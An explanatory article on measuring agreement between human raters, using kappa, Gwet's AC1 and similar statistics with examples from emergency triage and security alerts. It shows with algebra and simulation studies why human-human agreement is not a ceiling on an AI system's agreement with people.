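# Disagreement among human raters and the limit it sets on AI-human agreement

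## How agreement between raters is measured

Inter-rater agreement is how often different people give the same case the same label. Geijer, Båth and Wessman (2025) note in *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* that radiologists have documented large differences between readers of the same images since the 1940s. Agreement matters for artificial intelligence because developers often train and score AI systems on human decisions, such as which patient a nurse sends in first (triage), which security alert an analyst passes to a senior colleague (escalation), or which action of an AI agent a supervisor allows (approval). The operator is the person whose decisions the system assists, imitates or has to match.

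Raters often decide the same case differently. In Henning, Lydersen and Døllner's *A reliability study of the rapid emergency triage and treatment system* (2016), 19 nurses in a Norwegian children's emergency department, all trained in the same triage system, rated the same 20 written cases. The 12 who still worked there nine months later rated them again. In 19 of the 31 ratings of case 17, the nurse let the child wait up to four hours for a doctor. The limit was two hours in six ratings and twenty minutes in the other six.

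Suppose a hospital buys an AI system to rate such children and checks its ratings against those of its nurses. Does disagreement among the nurses limit the score the system can reach? If the system learns from only one nurse's decisions, does it learn how urgent the children's cases are or how that nurse tends to decide? To answer either question clearly, we need to know what an agreement figure measures.

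### Raw agreement and kappa

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of cases to which two raters gave the same label. If two security analysts review the same 100 alerts and each escalates 10, with 5 of them in common, they agree on those 5 and on the 85 that neither escalated, so their percent agreement is 90%.

| | B escalates | B closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A escalates | 5 | 5 | 10 |
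| A closes | 5 | 85 | 90 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

They agree on 5 + 85 = 90 alerts, so raw agreement is 0.90. Most of that agreement comes from the rarity of escalations. If each analyst had picked 10 alerts at random, both would escalate a given alert with probability 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 and both would close it with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, giving an expected agreement of 0.82.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

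κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce. Multiplying the two raters' shares for each label and adding the products gives pₑ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 at chance level, and negative when the raters match less often than chance. For the two analysts, kappa is (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.08 / 0.18 = 0.44. If they had each escalated half of the alerts and still agreed on 90, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.80.

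The table shows the same thing without a formula. Of the 15 alerts that at least one analyst escalated, both escalated only 5. An analyst who closed all 100 alerts without reviewing them would still agree with a colleague on 90, the same raw agreement as an analyst who reviewed them, but kappa would be 0. Similarly, in *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study that tracks AI harms through social media commentary, kappa fell to 0.000 on subsets where one of the two annotators always picked the dominant label, although raw agreement was high.

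Kappa can be low even when raters agree on nearly every case. Many researchers consider this a defect and call it the prevalence paradox. One popular remedy is Gwet's AC1, which keeps the form of kappa's formula but estimates chance agreement differently. With two labels, AC1 takes chance agreement to be 2π(1 − π), where π is the average share of cases that the raters escalate. For the two analysts, that is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.18, so AC1 is 0.72 / 0.82 = 0.88, twice the kappa from the same table. The two coefficients can differ as much on real data. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), annotators answered "yes" to one question in only 11.8% of cases, and kappa was 0.411 while AC1 was 0.846.

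AC1 seems a poor measure to rely on alone for escalation work if the goal is to find rare alerts, because it is 0.89 for the sleeping analyst and 0.88 for the one who stayed awake. Kappa has a different weakness, in that a few cases can change it a lot. Had the analysts agreed on 7 escalations instead of 5, kappa would be 0.67, and with 3 it would be 0.22. The practical solution is to report raw agreement next to the corrected figure, as *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does for its skewed safety labels, and preferably the whole table of counts as well.

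The other common statistics differ mainly in the kind of data they fit.

| Statistic | When it fits |
|---|---|
| Percent agreement | A plain first figure for two raters, with no allowance for chance |
| Cohen's kappa | Two raters, unordered labels |
| Weighted kappa | Two raters, ordered labels such as urgency levels, where a near miss should count for less than a wide one |
| Fleiss' kappa | Several raters, unordered labels, the same number of ratings on every case |
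| Krippendorff's alpha | Any number of raters, any kind of scale, gaps in the data |
| Gwet's AC1 | Two or more raters, unordered labels, one label much commoner than the rest |

The choice between simple and weighted kappa can change the result considerably. In *Reliability of Canadian Emergency Department Triage and Acuity Scale (CTAS)*, senior and junior nurses in Saudi Arabia rated the same triage scenarios, and their agreement was 0.632 by simple kappa and 0.770 by weighted kappa. Most triage scales have five levels and many disagreements are by one level, so a weighted figure will usually be higher than an unweighted one.

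### What counts as good agreement

Whether a kappa of 0.44 is considered good depends on the scale used. In 1977 the statisticians Landis and Koch called 0.21 to 0.40 "fair", 0.41 to 0.60 "moderate", and 0.61 to 0.80 "substantial". These labels became widely used, though Landis and Koch based the boundaries on opinion, not evidence. Joseph Fleiss later chose different but equally arbitrary boundaries, under which 0.44 is "fair to good". According to Beigman Klebanov and Beigman, in *From Annotator Agreement to Noise Models*, computational linguists had meanwhile settled on a minimum of about 0.67, by which they would discard the two analysts' labels.

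The Landis and Koch labels for levels of agreement don't transfer well from one statistic to another. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* reports that two clinicians' diagnoses of a personality disorder had a kappa of .565, or "moderate" agreement, but an AC1 of .757, or "substantial" agreement. Geijer and colleagues consider it inappropriate to apply these labels to AC1, but people do something very similar. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, for example, Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026) compared an AI reviewer of data analyses with the majority of three human reviewers and described the resulting AC1 of 0.52 as "moderate agreement".

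Kappa also depends on which cases the raters saw. In *Optimizing triage consistency in Australian emergency departments*, 42 nurses rated 237 written scenarios, with a kappa of 0.412. On the 92 scenarios where at least 70% of the nurses chose the same category, kappa was 0.632. The same nurses used the same scale, and dropping the contentious cases was enough to raise their agreement from "moderate" to "substantial". A higher kappa in one field than in another therefore doesn't by itself show that people in the first field judge better. Geijer and colleagues would allow comparisons between studies only in broad terms.

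### Agreement and accuracy

These statistics measure whether raters agree, not whether they are right. If every alert has one correct answer, at least one analyst is wrong on each of the 10 alerts where the two disagree. They could also both be wrong on any number of the 90 alerts where they agree.

In *Nurses' accuracy and self-perceived ability using the Emergency Severity Index triage tool*, Jordi, Grossmann and colleagues (2015) show that raters can agree well with each other and still often be wrong. Sixty-nine triage nurses in four Swiss hospitals each rated 30 written cases on the Emergency Severity Index, a scale from 1 (needs a life-saving intervention now) to 5 (needs no tests or treatments that count as resources). The correct answers came from the scale's handbook. Krippendorff's alpha among the nurses was 0.78, which most conventions would call good, but 59.6% of their ratings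 matched the handbook. In one hospital, alpha was 0.80, yet the nurses rated 86% of the level 1 cases as less urgent than level 1.

Part of that gap arises because alpha for ordered levels gives partial credit for near misses, while the accuracy figure gives none. But partial credit can't explain the case of a patient with chronic lung disease, shortness of breath and fever, which only one of the 69 nurses rated as the handbook did. Jordi and colleagues offer two explanations for high agreement with low accuracy. The nurses' training may have been similar enough to teach them all the same mistakes, or the cases may have been unclear, which would make the handbook's answers suspect. The researchers thought this case might be ambiguous, because it's debatable whether the patient needed an *immediate* intervention. When 68 trained nurses disagree with an answer key, it isn't obvious whether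 to correct the nurses or the key, and an AI system trained on the nurses' ratings would reproduce their shared judgments either way.

### Three sources of disagreement

A single coefficient also doesn't show why people disagree. The usual way to break disagreement into components comes from *Noise* (Kahneman, Sibony and Sunstein, 2021), a book about unwanted variation in professional judgment. It separates bias, the error people share, from noise, the variation between them, and divides noise into level, pattern and occasion noise.

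A level difference is a stable difference in overall strictness. In the second part of Henning and colleagues' study, a regular nurse and a more experienced research nurse independently triaged each of 180 real children. The research nurses put 40 children in the least urgent of four categories, and the regular nurses put 27 there. The average gap was small, about a tenth of a level, but the research nurses tended to rate the children as less urgent.

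A pattern difference is a stable difference in how people weigh particular kinds of case. The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *Emergency Triage Education Kit* (2024) lists scenarios on which fewer than 70% of nurses agreed. They include a nine-week-old boy with a fever who is feeding less than usual, and a 60-year-old woman who arrives in tears at night, terrified by recurring thoughts that her grandchildren will come to harm. If one nurse moved feverish infants up the queue and anxious adults down, and a colleague did the reverse, their average ratings over a shift could be identical, but they would still disagree about both of these patients.

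Some pattern differences reflect local practice rather than a personal quirk. In *Chapter 9. Practice Cases*, a set of training cases for the Emergency Severity Index, an 18-year-old asks for emergency contraception. The official answer is level 5, or level 4 if the hospital routinely sends pregnancy tests to its laboratory. Two nurses from different hospitals could therefore consistently disagree about this patient while both following the rules. A pattern difference is an idiosyncrasy only if it is a stable habit of one rater that other competent raters don't share and that outcomes don't support.

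Occasion noise is variation in one person's decisions on the same case from one time to another, caused by fatigue, mood, hurry or whatever came just before. It lowers self-agreement, which is how often a person gives the same case the same label again. The Saudi triage nurses, both senior and junior, matched their own ratings at a kappa of 0.871, which is high but short of perfect agreement at 1. The Norwegian nurses' mean rating hardly changed over nine months, but individual nurses may have changed their ratings in opposite directions that canceled out in the mean.

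According to Sibony and Sunstein's summary of *Noise*, pattern noise is in many cases the largest of the three kinds of noise. The ratings of the Norwegian written cases are consistent with this but don't confirm it. Henning and colleagues divided the variance of the ratings into 0.627 from differences between the cases, 0.002 from differences between the nurses' averages, and a remainder of 0.139. Differences in strictness therefore accounted for almost none of the disagreement. The remainder combines pattern noise and occasion noise, which their model can't separate. To separate them, researchers need the same people to rate the same cases at least twice, and then need to look at how each person's ratings changed, rather than at the average.

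A system that learns from one operator can pick up that person's strictness and pattern of judgment, because both recur from case to case. It mostly can't learn occasion noise, because the case file rarely contains what caused it.

### What the system is scored against

An AI system's agreement score is always agreement with some reference label, and there are four kinds:

- One person's label, which comes with that person's habits and with the occasion noise of the day.
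- A majority vote among several people, like the two-out-of-three rule that Miao and colleagues used. It averages out some individual scatter and keeps any error that most of the voters share.
- An adjudicated label, which an expert or a panel settles after considering the case with care. Henning and colleagues scored their nurses against the consensus of the research group. Geijer and colleagues warn that in such discussions the more experienced rater may sway the other.
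- A later outcome, meaning what in fact happened to the patient, the post or the network.

Some studies mix these methods. In a Brazilian study, *Accuracy of emergency department triage using the Emergency Severity Index*, the treating physician assigned a second triage level at the end of the visit. By then the physician knew which resources the patient had used and how the patient had fared.

The same answer can be right by one label and wrong by another. In the Swiss lung disease case, a system that gave the nurses' most common answer would match the majority vote but not the handbook's answer. So the familiar claim that human agreement is an upper limit for a machine means little until someone specifies which label the machine has to match.

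Keeping only the items on which all annotators agree can still leave some unreliable labels, because annotators can agree by chance. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman estimated how many could remain, under the simplifying assumption that annotators always agree on easy items and choose at random on hard ones. If two annotators agree on 900 of 1,000 items and the labels are evenly split, kappa is 0.80, but up to 125 of the 900 agreed labels, or nearly 14%, could be chance agreements, at 95% confidence. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 items, kappa might be only about 0.64, yet at most 5% of those 660 labels would be noise. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman admit that the model is crude, but it shows that a data set with a lower kappa can have cleaner labels.

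For some purposes, researchers can check ratings against outcomes instead of other raters' opinions. In *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index*, Sax, Warton and colleagues (2023) examined 5.3 million emergency visits in 21 American hospitals and estimated that about a third had received the wrong triage level, without asking a second nurse to rate any of them. But triage changes outcomes. If a nurse rushes a child to a doctor, the child may do well because of the rush, and will then look in the records like a child who could have waited. In security, when an analyst closes an alert, often nobody finds out whether it was an attack.

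## Mathematics and simulation: when human disagreement limits an AI system

Many researchers assume that an AI system can't agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If two nurses give the same triage level to 75% of patients, on this view 75% is the best score a system could get against either nurse. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) made this its main hypothesis and used it to judge which of its classifiers had little room left to improve.

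Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers, some by leading researchers in language processing, that explicitly state the assumption that agreement among human raters sets an upper limit on machine performance. They looked for the original source of the idea and asked a professional literature search service to do the same, but neither search found a source that established it. Simple algebra shows that the assumption is false in general.

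### Cases with a correct answer

Suppose every alert either is or isn't a real attack, and two analysts each judge it correctly with probability p. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so one analyst's mistake on an alert doesn't make the other's more likely. Both are right with probability p² and both are wrong with probability (1 − p)², so they agree at rate p² + (1 − p)². A system that is always right agrees with an analyst whenever the analyst is right, so its agreement rate is p.

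At p = 0.85, the analysts agree with each other on 0.7225 + 0.0225 = 74.5% of alerts, while the perfect system agrees with each of them on 85%. The analysts agree with each other less often because both make errors and the system makes none.

An imperfect system can agree with the analysts more often than they agree with each other. If it is right with probability q, it agrees with an analyst at rate qp + (1 − q)(1 − p). This exceeds the analysts' rate of agreement with each other by (q − p)(2p − 1), which is positive whenever the system is more accurate than the analysts and the analysts do better than a coin toss. At q = 0.90, for example, the system agrees with each analyst on 78% of alerts. A system that scores 74.5% is only as accurate as the analysts, so a developer who treated that score as the ceiling would stop too early.

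With more than two possible labels, two raters can both be wrong and still disagree. Qu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *TripScore*, a benchmark for AI travel planning, use a version of the formula for K labels:

A = r² + (1 − r)² / (K − 1)

Here A is the agreement between two raters and r is the probability that a rater is right. The formula assumes errors are spread evenly over the K − 1 wrong labels. Qu and colleagues showed travel experts 1,468 pairs of itineraries, with three experts judging each pair. An expert could prefer the first itinerary, prefer the second or reject both, so K is 3. Two experts agreed 71.69% of the time on average, which gives r = 0.839.

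Qu and colleagues' automatic scoring system agreed with the experts' labels on 60.29% of pairs. If the system is right with probability s and an expert is right with probability r, they should agree at rate sr + (1 − s)(1 − r)/(K − 1), where K is the number of possible labels. Solving for s gives 0.689. Qu and colleagues divide this by r, which is 0.839, and report that the system reaches about 82.1% of the human ceiling.

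That estimate is probably too high, because the formula assumes a comparison with one expert. The 60.29% is agreement with the majority vote of three, which is more reliable than one person's judgment. Under the same assumptions, the majority would be right on about 96% of the pairs that have a majority. Using that figure for the reference lowers the system's estimated accuracy to about 0.62, or 74% of the human figure. The comparison also left out pairs without a clear winner, so choosing between the two itineraries at random would have scored 50%.

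Qu and colleagues checked their model by predicting how often all three experts would agree. They predicted about 59%, and the actual figure was 59.00%. But the check could hardly have failed, because when three people rate every case, the share of unanimous cases follows almost entirely from the pairwise agreement. Here it has to be 57.5% plus half the share of pairs on which the experts gave three different answers. The match is therefore little help in judging whether the experts' errors were independent.

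### Cases with no correct answer

Some decisions have no correct answer to check against, even in principle. Suppose 80% of moderators would remove a certain post, 20% would leave it up, and no rule settles who is right. Two moderators picked at random agree with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 68%. A system that removes the post agrees with a random moderator 80% of the time.

The same holds for any number of labels and any split of opinion. Let p₁, p₂, …, p_K be the shares of raters who would choose each of the K labels, and let M be the largest share.

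1. Two raters picked at random agree with probability p₁² + p₂² + … + p_K².
2. No share is larger than M, so each p_k² is at most M × p_k.
3. The shares add up to 1, so the sum in step 1 is at most M × 1 = M.
4. A system that gives the most common label agrees with a random rater with probability M.

Predicting the most common label therefore never scores below human-human agreement in any single case, so it can't score below it on average either. In a given case, the two are equal only when every label that anyone chooses is equally popular, as in a unanimous case or an even split. The proof doesn't require that raters' errors be independent or that a correct answer exist, but the system must be able to identify the most common label.

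The proof covers raw agreement, not kappa. In a hypothetical queue, half of the alerts look harmless, and 10% of analysts would escalate each of them. The other half look doubtful, and 40% would escalate each. Closing is the most common choice for every alert. A system that closes everything agrees with a random analyst 75% of the time, compared with 67% for two analysts, but its kappa is 0 and theirs is 0.12. A system that escalates all the doubtful alerts has a raw agreement of 65% and a kappa of 0.30. So human-human kappa isn't a ceiling either, but the system that exceeds it isn't the one with the highest raw agreement.

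### A model of one operator

The same reasoning applies to ratings on a scale, such as urgency from 0 to 100. Researchers often measure agreement between such ratings with a correlation, which is 1 when two sets of ratings rise and fall together perfectly and 0 when they are unrelated. They can also use the correlation to work out what a system should learn from one person.

Take an operator, A, and treat each of A's ratings as the sum of four independent parts:

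- the urgency that operators in general see in the case, with a variance of 50 across cases
- A's pattern, meaning how A's view of this kind of case differs from the general view, with a variance of 20
- occasion noise, with a variance of 20
- A's level, which is the same for every case

The level adds nothing to the variance, because adding five points to all of A's ratings doesn't change how they rise and fall. The total variance of A's ratings is 50 + 20 + 20 = 90, as it is for every other operator. The correlation between two sets of ratings is the variance they share divided by the square root of the product of their total variances.

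| Comparison | Variance in common | Calculation | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and another operator, B | 50 | 50 / 90 | 0.56 |
| A and A's repeat ratings | 70 | 70 / 90 | 0.78 |
| Ideal model of A, and A | 70 | 70 / √(70 × 90) | 0.88 |
| Ideal model of A, and B | 50 | 50 / √(70 × 90) | 0.63 |
| Model of the shared judgment, and any operator | 50 | 50 / √(50 × 90) | 0.75 |

Raters A and B share only the general view of each case. When A rates the same cases again, the two sets of ratings share both the general view and A's pattern, and only the occasion noise differs. An ideal model of A gives each case A's average rating over many occasions, so it contains the general view and A's pattern, which together have a variance of 70, but no noise. Because it has no noise, it agrees with A's ratings better than A's own repeat ratings do. A model of the shared judgment contains only the general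 view.

The last three rows give the predicted results of training a system on one person, A. With enough data, the system should match A better than a system trained on the shared judgment would (0.88 against 0.75), but match everyone else worse (0.63 against 0.75). It should still match B better than A does (0.63 against 0.56), because it has A's consistent habits without A's random errors. If a developer compares only these last two figures, the system will seem to agree with B better than a human does, even though it has copied all of A's habits. It is more useful to compare the 0.63 with the 0.75 that a model of the shared judgment would reach.

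In this example, a system whose correlation with A is above 0.75 has learned some of A's pattern, because knowing only the general view can't raise the correlation above that level. A system with a lower correlation may also have learned some of the pattern, if it learned both the pattern and the general view badly. These correlations can't be used to tell whether A's pattern reflects skill or habit. If A were the only nurse in the department who recognizes a rare infection early, that skill would also count as pattern variance. Distinguishing skill from habit requires comparing A's ratings with outcomes or a carefully adjudicated standard.

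The correlation between two operators doesn't show how much of their disagreement comes from stable individual patterns that a model could copy. Suppose the pattern variance were 5 and the occasion noise 35. The two operators would still correlate at 0.56, but A's repeat ratings would correlate at only 0.61. The ideal model of A would correlate at 0.78 with A and 0.71 with B, so training on A alone would make much less difference. Distinguishing between these two situations requires repeat ratings from A.

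Real systems also fall short of the ideal model. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) examined algorithms that predict individual annotators' ratings and found larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with the others. The algorithms may have learned the general view more easily than personal patterns, or those annotators' ratings may have been noisier.

### The square-root rule

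As a general rule, the ceiling is the square root of the correlation between two sets of human ratings. In the table, the ceiling of 0.75 against any operator is the square root of 0.56, the correlation between two operators. The ceiling of 0.88 against A is the square root of 0.78, the correlation between A's ratings and A's repeat ratings. A correlation between 0 and 1 is smaller than its square root, so human-human correlation understates the ceiling unless people agree perfectly or not at all.

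Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, proves a version of this rule for averages of several ratings. No model's correlation with the average ratings can exceed the square root of the share of their variance that comes from real differences between the items. The square of this limit is the expected correlation between two independent rounds of rating. Cumlin tested the second claim on four data sets by splitting the raters into two halves. For a set of speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the measured one was 0.801. The worst match, on another speech data set, was 0.258 against 0.297.

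Uto (2026), in *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, derives similar limits for weighted kappa and checks them by simulation. Each run assigned true scores from 0 to 10 to 1,000 essays, and two simulated raters then scored the essays with random errors. The table shows how closely the two raters agreed with each other and how closely their average score agreed with the true score.

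| Typical size of a rater's error, in points | Rater with rater | True score with raters' average |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 1 | 0.895 | 0.961 |
| 2 | 0.683 | 0.890 |
| 3 | 0.482 | 0.797 |

It hardly matters which column a developer treats as the limit when raters are nearly consistent, but the first column is far too low when they are noisy. Uto also calculates how well a system as noisy as one human rater would agree with the average of two raters. With errors of two points, the estimate is 0.749, higher than the 0.683 between the raters themselves, only because an average contains less error than one person's score.

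### Real systems and simulated annotators

Boguslav and Cohen also looked for systems that had scored above human-human agreement. The search service collected about 100 papers that reported both figures, and six of them described 20 such systems in total. The tasks included finding medical terms in clinical notes, detecting lies in court testimony and spotting misplaced stress in the German of French speakers. For these systems, the median human-human agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836.

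Twenty counterexamples refute the claim that systems never exceed human agreement, but they don't show how often systems do. In the wider results from the same group of papers, systems that stayed below human agreement had a median score of 0.5865, against a human median of 0.7647. The comparison also mixes measures, because most of the papers reported system performance as F1, which combines the share of a system's positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives that it finds. F1 equals kappa only when chance agreement is practically zero.

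Boguslav and Cohen cite a rank correlation of 0.807 between system scores and human agreement as evidence that the 20 results aren't flukes. The argument is weak because they had selected systems that scored above human agreement. Where human agreement was high, the system's score had to be higher still, so the selection alone would produce some correlation.

Simulations avoid these problems because the researcher controls how the raters decide. Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, began with two simulated annotators who follow the same rule. Each case has one feature, x, drawn from a normal distribution, and an annotator says yes with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), which is 50% at x = 0 and 88% at x = 2. Both annotators labeled the same 100 test cases, and each labeled half of 1,000 training cases. Richie and colleagues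 then trained a logistic regression, a simple statistical model, on the combined training labels.

Over 100 runs, the annotators agreed with each other at an average kappa of 0.16, and the model agreed with them at about 0.35. F1 was 0.58 between the annotators and 0.67 between the model and the annotators. Although the model had learned from noisy labels, it always gave the more likely answer, while the annotators gave it only most of the time. Both annotators followed the same rule, so they could also represent one person labeling the test cases twice. This means that a person's agreement with themselves doesn't set an upper limit on the model's agreement with them either.

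The second experiment made the annotators more realistic in three ways. Richie and colleagues made one annotator more inclined than the other to say yes (a level difference). They also made both annotators more consistent and let them use a second feature that the model couldn't see, just as a nurse can see a child's color and posture while a system may have only the written notes. In addition, they tried a noisy version of the model that sometimes gave the less likely answer. They ran each of the 54 combinations of settings 400 times.

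| Weight of the hidden feature (the visible one has weight 1) | Settings where the consistent model beat human-human agreement | Settings where the noisy model did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| 0.25 | 9 of 9 | 7 of 9 |
| 0.5 | 8 of 9 | 4 of 9 |

When one annotator was stricter than the other, the model's threshold fell between theirs, so the model was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. The model also agreed with the annotators more than they agreed with each other in the setting that Richie and colleagues consider realistic, where the annotators had a kappa of 0.61, differed slightly in strictness and used some information that the model lacked.

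The model's 46 wins in 54 settings don't estimate how often real systems win, because Richie and colleagues chose the weights of the hidden feature so that both results would occur. The annotators also differed only in level, not in pattern, and the model always learned from both of them, so the experiments don't show what happens when a system learns from one person with unusual views about particular kinds of cases.

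In the variance example, a system that captures more than 56% of the shared variance of 50 exceeds the human-human correlation of 0.56. The two figures match by algebra, whatever the variances are. So the less people agree, the less of the shared variance a system needs to capture to exceed their agreement. This is a reason not to be too impressed when a system does so on a task where people barely agree.

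### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (Xu, Walder and Xu, 2023) uses two bounds to detect, without knowing the correct answers, when a system is more accurate than the people who score it.

The first is an upper bound on human accuracy. Two raters agree whenever both are right, so their agreement rate is at least the probability that both are right. If one rater being right doesn't make the other less likely to be right, that probability is at least the product of their accuracies. Averaging over all pairs of raters shows that the average rater's accuracy is at most the square root of the average agreement. For the two analysts who agree on 74.5% of alerts, the bound is √0.745 = 86.3%, slightly above their true accuracy of 85%.

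The second is a lower bound on the system's accuracy, given by the system's agreement with the human majority vote. It requires that when the majority is wrong, the system is at least as likely to give the correct answer as to repeat the majority's mistake. The cases where only the system is right then at least make up for the cases where both make the same mistake.

If the second number is larger than the first, the system is more accurate than the average rater. If it's smaller, the test is inconclusive. Xu and colleagues applied the test to language models from 2018 to 2020. One task, with five annotators, was to judge whether one sentence follows from another. They put the average annotator's accuracy at no more than 90.4%, and the best model agreed with the majority on 91.9% of items. For classifying film reviews as positive or negative, the figures were 96.0% and 97.1%. With five grades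 of sentiment, the best model reached 59.1%, well below the upper bound of 79.0% for the average annotator.

These margins are small, so sampling error matters. In the 2021 version of *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, Xu and colleagues calculated more than 99.9% confidence for the sentence task, which had 10,000 test items, but at most 62% for the two-way film-review task, which had 1,821.

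### When raters share errors

Both the TripScore formula and the lower bound of Xu and colleagues can fail when raters make the same mistakes. In the earlier example, each analyst is right 85% of the time. If 10% of the alerts are attacks disguised as routine traffic, each analyst might be right on only 15% of those and still right on 85% of the rest. Two analysts would still agree on 74.5% of alerts, because 0.15² + 0.85² equals 0.85² + 0.15². The agreement figures are unchanged, so the TripScore formula would still put the analysts' accuracy at 85%, although it is now 0.9 × 0.85 + 0.1 × 0.15 = 78%.

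This team might have to choose between two systems. The first is always right and agrees with an analyst on 78% of alerts. The second always gives the analysts' most common answer, so it misses every disguised attack, but it agrees with an analyst on 85% of alerts. A buyer who chose by agreement would take the second system. If more than 15% of the alerts were disguised attacks, the first system would agree with the analysts less than they agree with each other.

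The lower bound fails here too. The second system matches the majority of a large team on every alert, so the bound would put its accuracy at 100%, but it is actually 90%. The bound rests on the assumption that the system mostly doesn't repeat the majority's mistakes, and this system does repeat them.

Xu and colleagues tested their assumptions on images where the task was to find the most common color or shape, and the assumptions held. But their models had learned from computer-generated examples, not from the annotators' answers. A system that learns from people's decisions is much more likely to repeat their mistakes. Xu and colleagues recommend collecting a small set of correct answers where possible to check the assumptions.

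The square-root rule has the same limitation. Uto defines an essay's true score as the average score that the whole population of raters would give it. If every rater overvalues long essays, the "true" scores of those essays will be too high, and a system must overvalue them too to reach the ceiling.

### A separate ceiling for each reference label

AI-human agreement has a ceiling once the cases, the information the system receives and the reference label are fixed, but human-human agreement isn't that ceiling.

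When the reference is one person's label, the limit depends on how consistently that person labels the same case. If rater A would escalate a certain alert on 90% of occasions, the best possible system agrees with A's decision 90% of the time, while two of A's own decisions on that alert match only 82% of the time. When the reference is a randomly chosen rater's label, the limit on each case is the share of raters who choose the most common label.

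**A majority vote or an average.** Combining more raters' judgments usually raises the limit. On the post that 80% of moderators would remove, a system that removes it matches the majority of three moderators 90% of the time and the majority of five 94% of the time. Extra votes don't help on a post that splits moderators evenly. In the variance example, averaging four operators would raise the ceiling for a model of the shared judgment from 0.75 to 0.91. An ideal model of operator A, who isn't one of the four, would reach only 0.77 with that average.

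This effect can be large. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe streets looked in photographs, and two ratings of the same photograph correlated at only about 0.14. By the square-root rule, a perfect model would reach 0.37 against one rating, but 0.74 against the average of the 7.4 ratings each photograph received. In *Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (2026), two raters of spoken fluency correlated at 0.39 on average. One rater correlated with the average of 80 raters at 0.62, and a perfect model could reach 0.99 against that average. A report could call any of these three numbers "human agreement". A system's own score also depends on the reference. In *A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (2026), an AI judge had a kappa of 0.53 to 0.58 with each of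 four annotators and 0.73 with their majority.

When a panel adjudicates the label, the limit depends on how often a second panel would reach the same decision from the same file. Agreement between the original raters doesn't measure this, because careful discussion may settle most of their disagreements.

When an AI system is scored against a later outcome, its highest possible accuracy depends on how well the information in the file predicts that outcome. If 30% of patients with identical files get worse, no system that sees only those files can be right about more than 70% of them. This limit is the same whether or not nurses agree about the patients.

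A ceiling estimated from only a few ratings per case can be much too high. If moderators are evenly split on a post and three of them vote, the largest share among the three votes is either 67% or 100% and averages 75%, although the true share is 50%. Inoshita (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Ceilings of Emotion Predictability from Human Label Variation*, studied this problem in a collection of online comments with about 3.4 annotators per comment and seven emotion categories. The lowest possible error rate came out at 26% or 39%, depending on the estimation method. The classifier that Inoshita tested had an error rate of 39%, so it had either a lot of room to improve or none. After also allowing for careless labeling, Inoshita claimed only that at least a third of the classifier's errors were unavoidable.

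## Studies of clinicians triaging the same patients

About 94% of American emergency departments sort their patients with the Emergency Severity Index, according to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023). When a patient arrives, an experienced nurse works through four questions in a fixed order:

- **A.** Does the patient need a lifesaving intervention now, such as help with breathing or a blood transfusion? If so, the patient is level 1.
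- **B.** Is the situation high-risk, or is the patient newly confused or in severe pain or distress? If so, the patient is level 2.
- **C.** How many kinds of resources will the patient need? Two or more means level 3, one means level 4 and none means level 5. A blood count and an electrolyte test are one resource because both are laboratory tests, while a blood count and a chest X-ray are two. Pills and crutches don't count.
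- **D.** Are any vital signs outside the limits for the patient's age? For an adult, the limits are a heart rate of 100, a breathing rate of 20 and an oxygen saturation of 92%. If so, the nurse considers a more urgent level.

Each step leaves room for judgment, so nurses who all follow the rules can give the same patient different levels. Suppose a 60-year-old woman arrives with a cough, a fever and a heart rate of 104. A nurse who suspects sepsis stops at B and gives her level 2. A second nurse, who doesn't suspect it but expects her to need blood tests and an X-ray, gets to level 3 and must then decide whether a pulse four beats over the limit justifies level 2. A third, who expects her to need only an X-ray, gets to level 4 and faces the same decision about her pulse.

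The rules for feverish babies give nurses different amounts of discretion depending on the baby's age. A nurse must assign at least level 2 to a baby under 29 days old with a temperature above 38°C, but should only "consider" it for a baby of one to three months. The nine-week-old boy whom Australian nurses disagreed about would be in the older group.

Step B seems to be the hardest. The Emergency Nurses Association cites research that found nurses were about 43% accurate at this step. It also reports that nurses in crowded departments have tended to rate patients by the number of free beds, and that colleagues sometimes press them to lower a rating. The same patient could therefore get a different level on a busy night, and a system given only the patient's file would lack the information to explain the difference.

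### Pooled results

Several teams have pooled agreement studies in meta-analyses. *Reliability of the emergency severity index meta-analysis* (2015) covers studies of that scale from six countries. Ebrahimi, Mirhaghi and colleagues (2020), in *Are Pediatric Triage Systems Reliable in the Emergency Department?*, pooled studies of children's triage on four scales. Pishbin, Ebrahimi and Mirhaghi (2019), in *Do physicians and nurses agree on triage levels in the emergency department?*, compared physicians' triage ratings with nurses'.

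| Meta-analysis | Studies | Pooled coefficient | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency Severity Index, all raters | 19 | 0.791 | 0.787 to 0.795 |
| Children's triage, four scales | 13 | 0.727 | 0.650 to 0.790 |
| Physicians with nurses | 12 | 0.756 | 0.659 to 0.828 |

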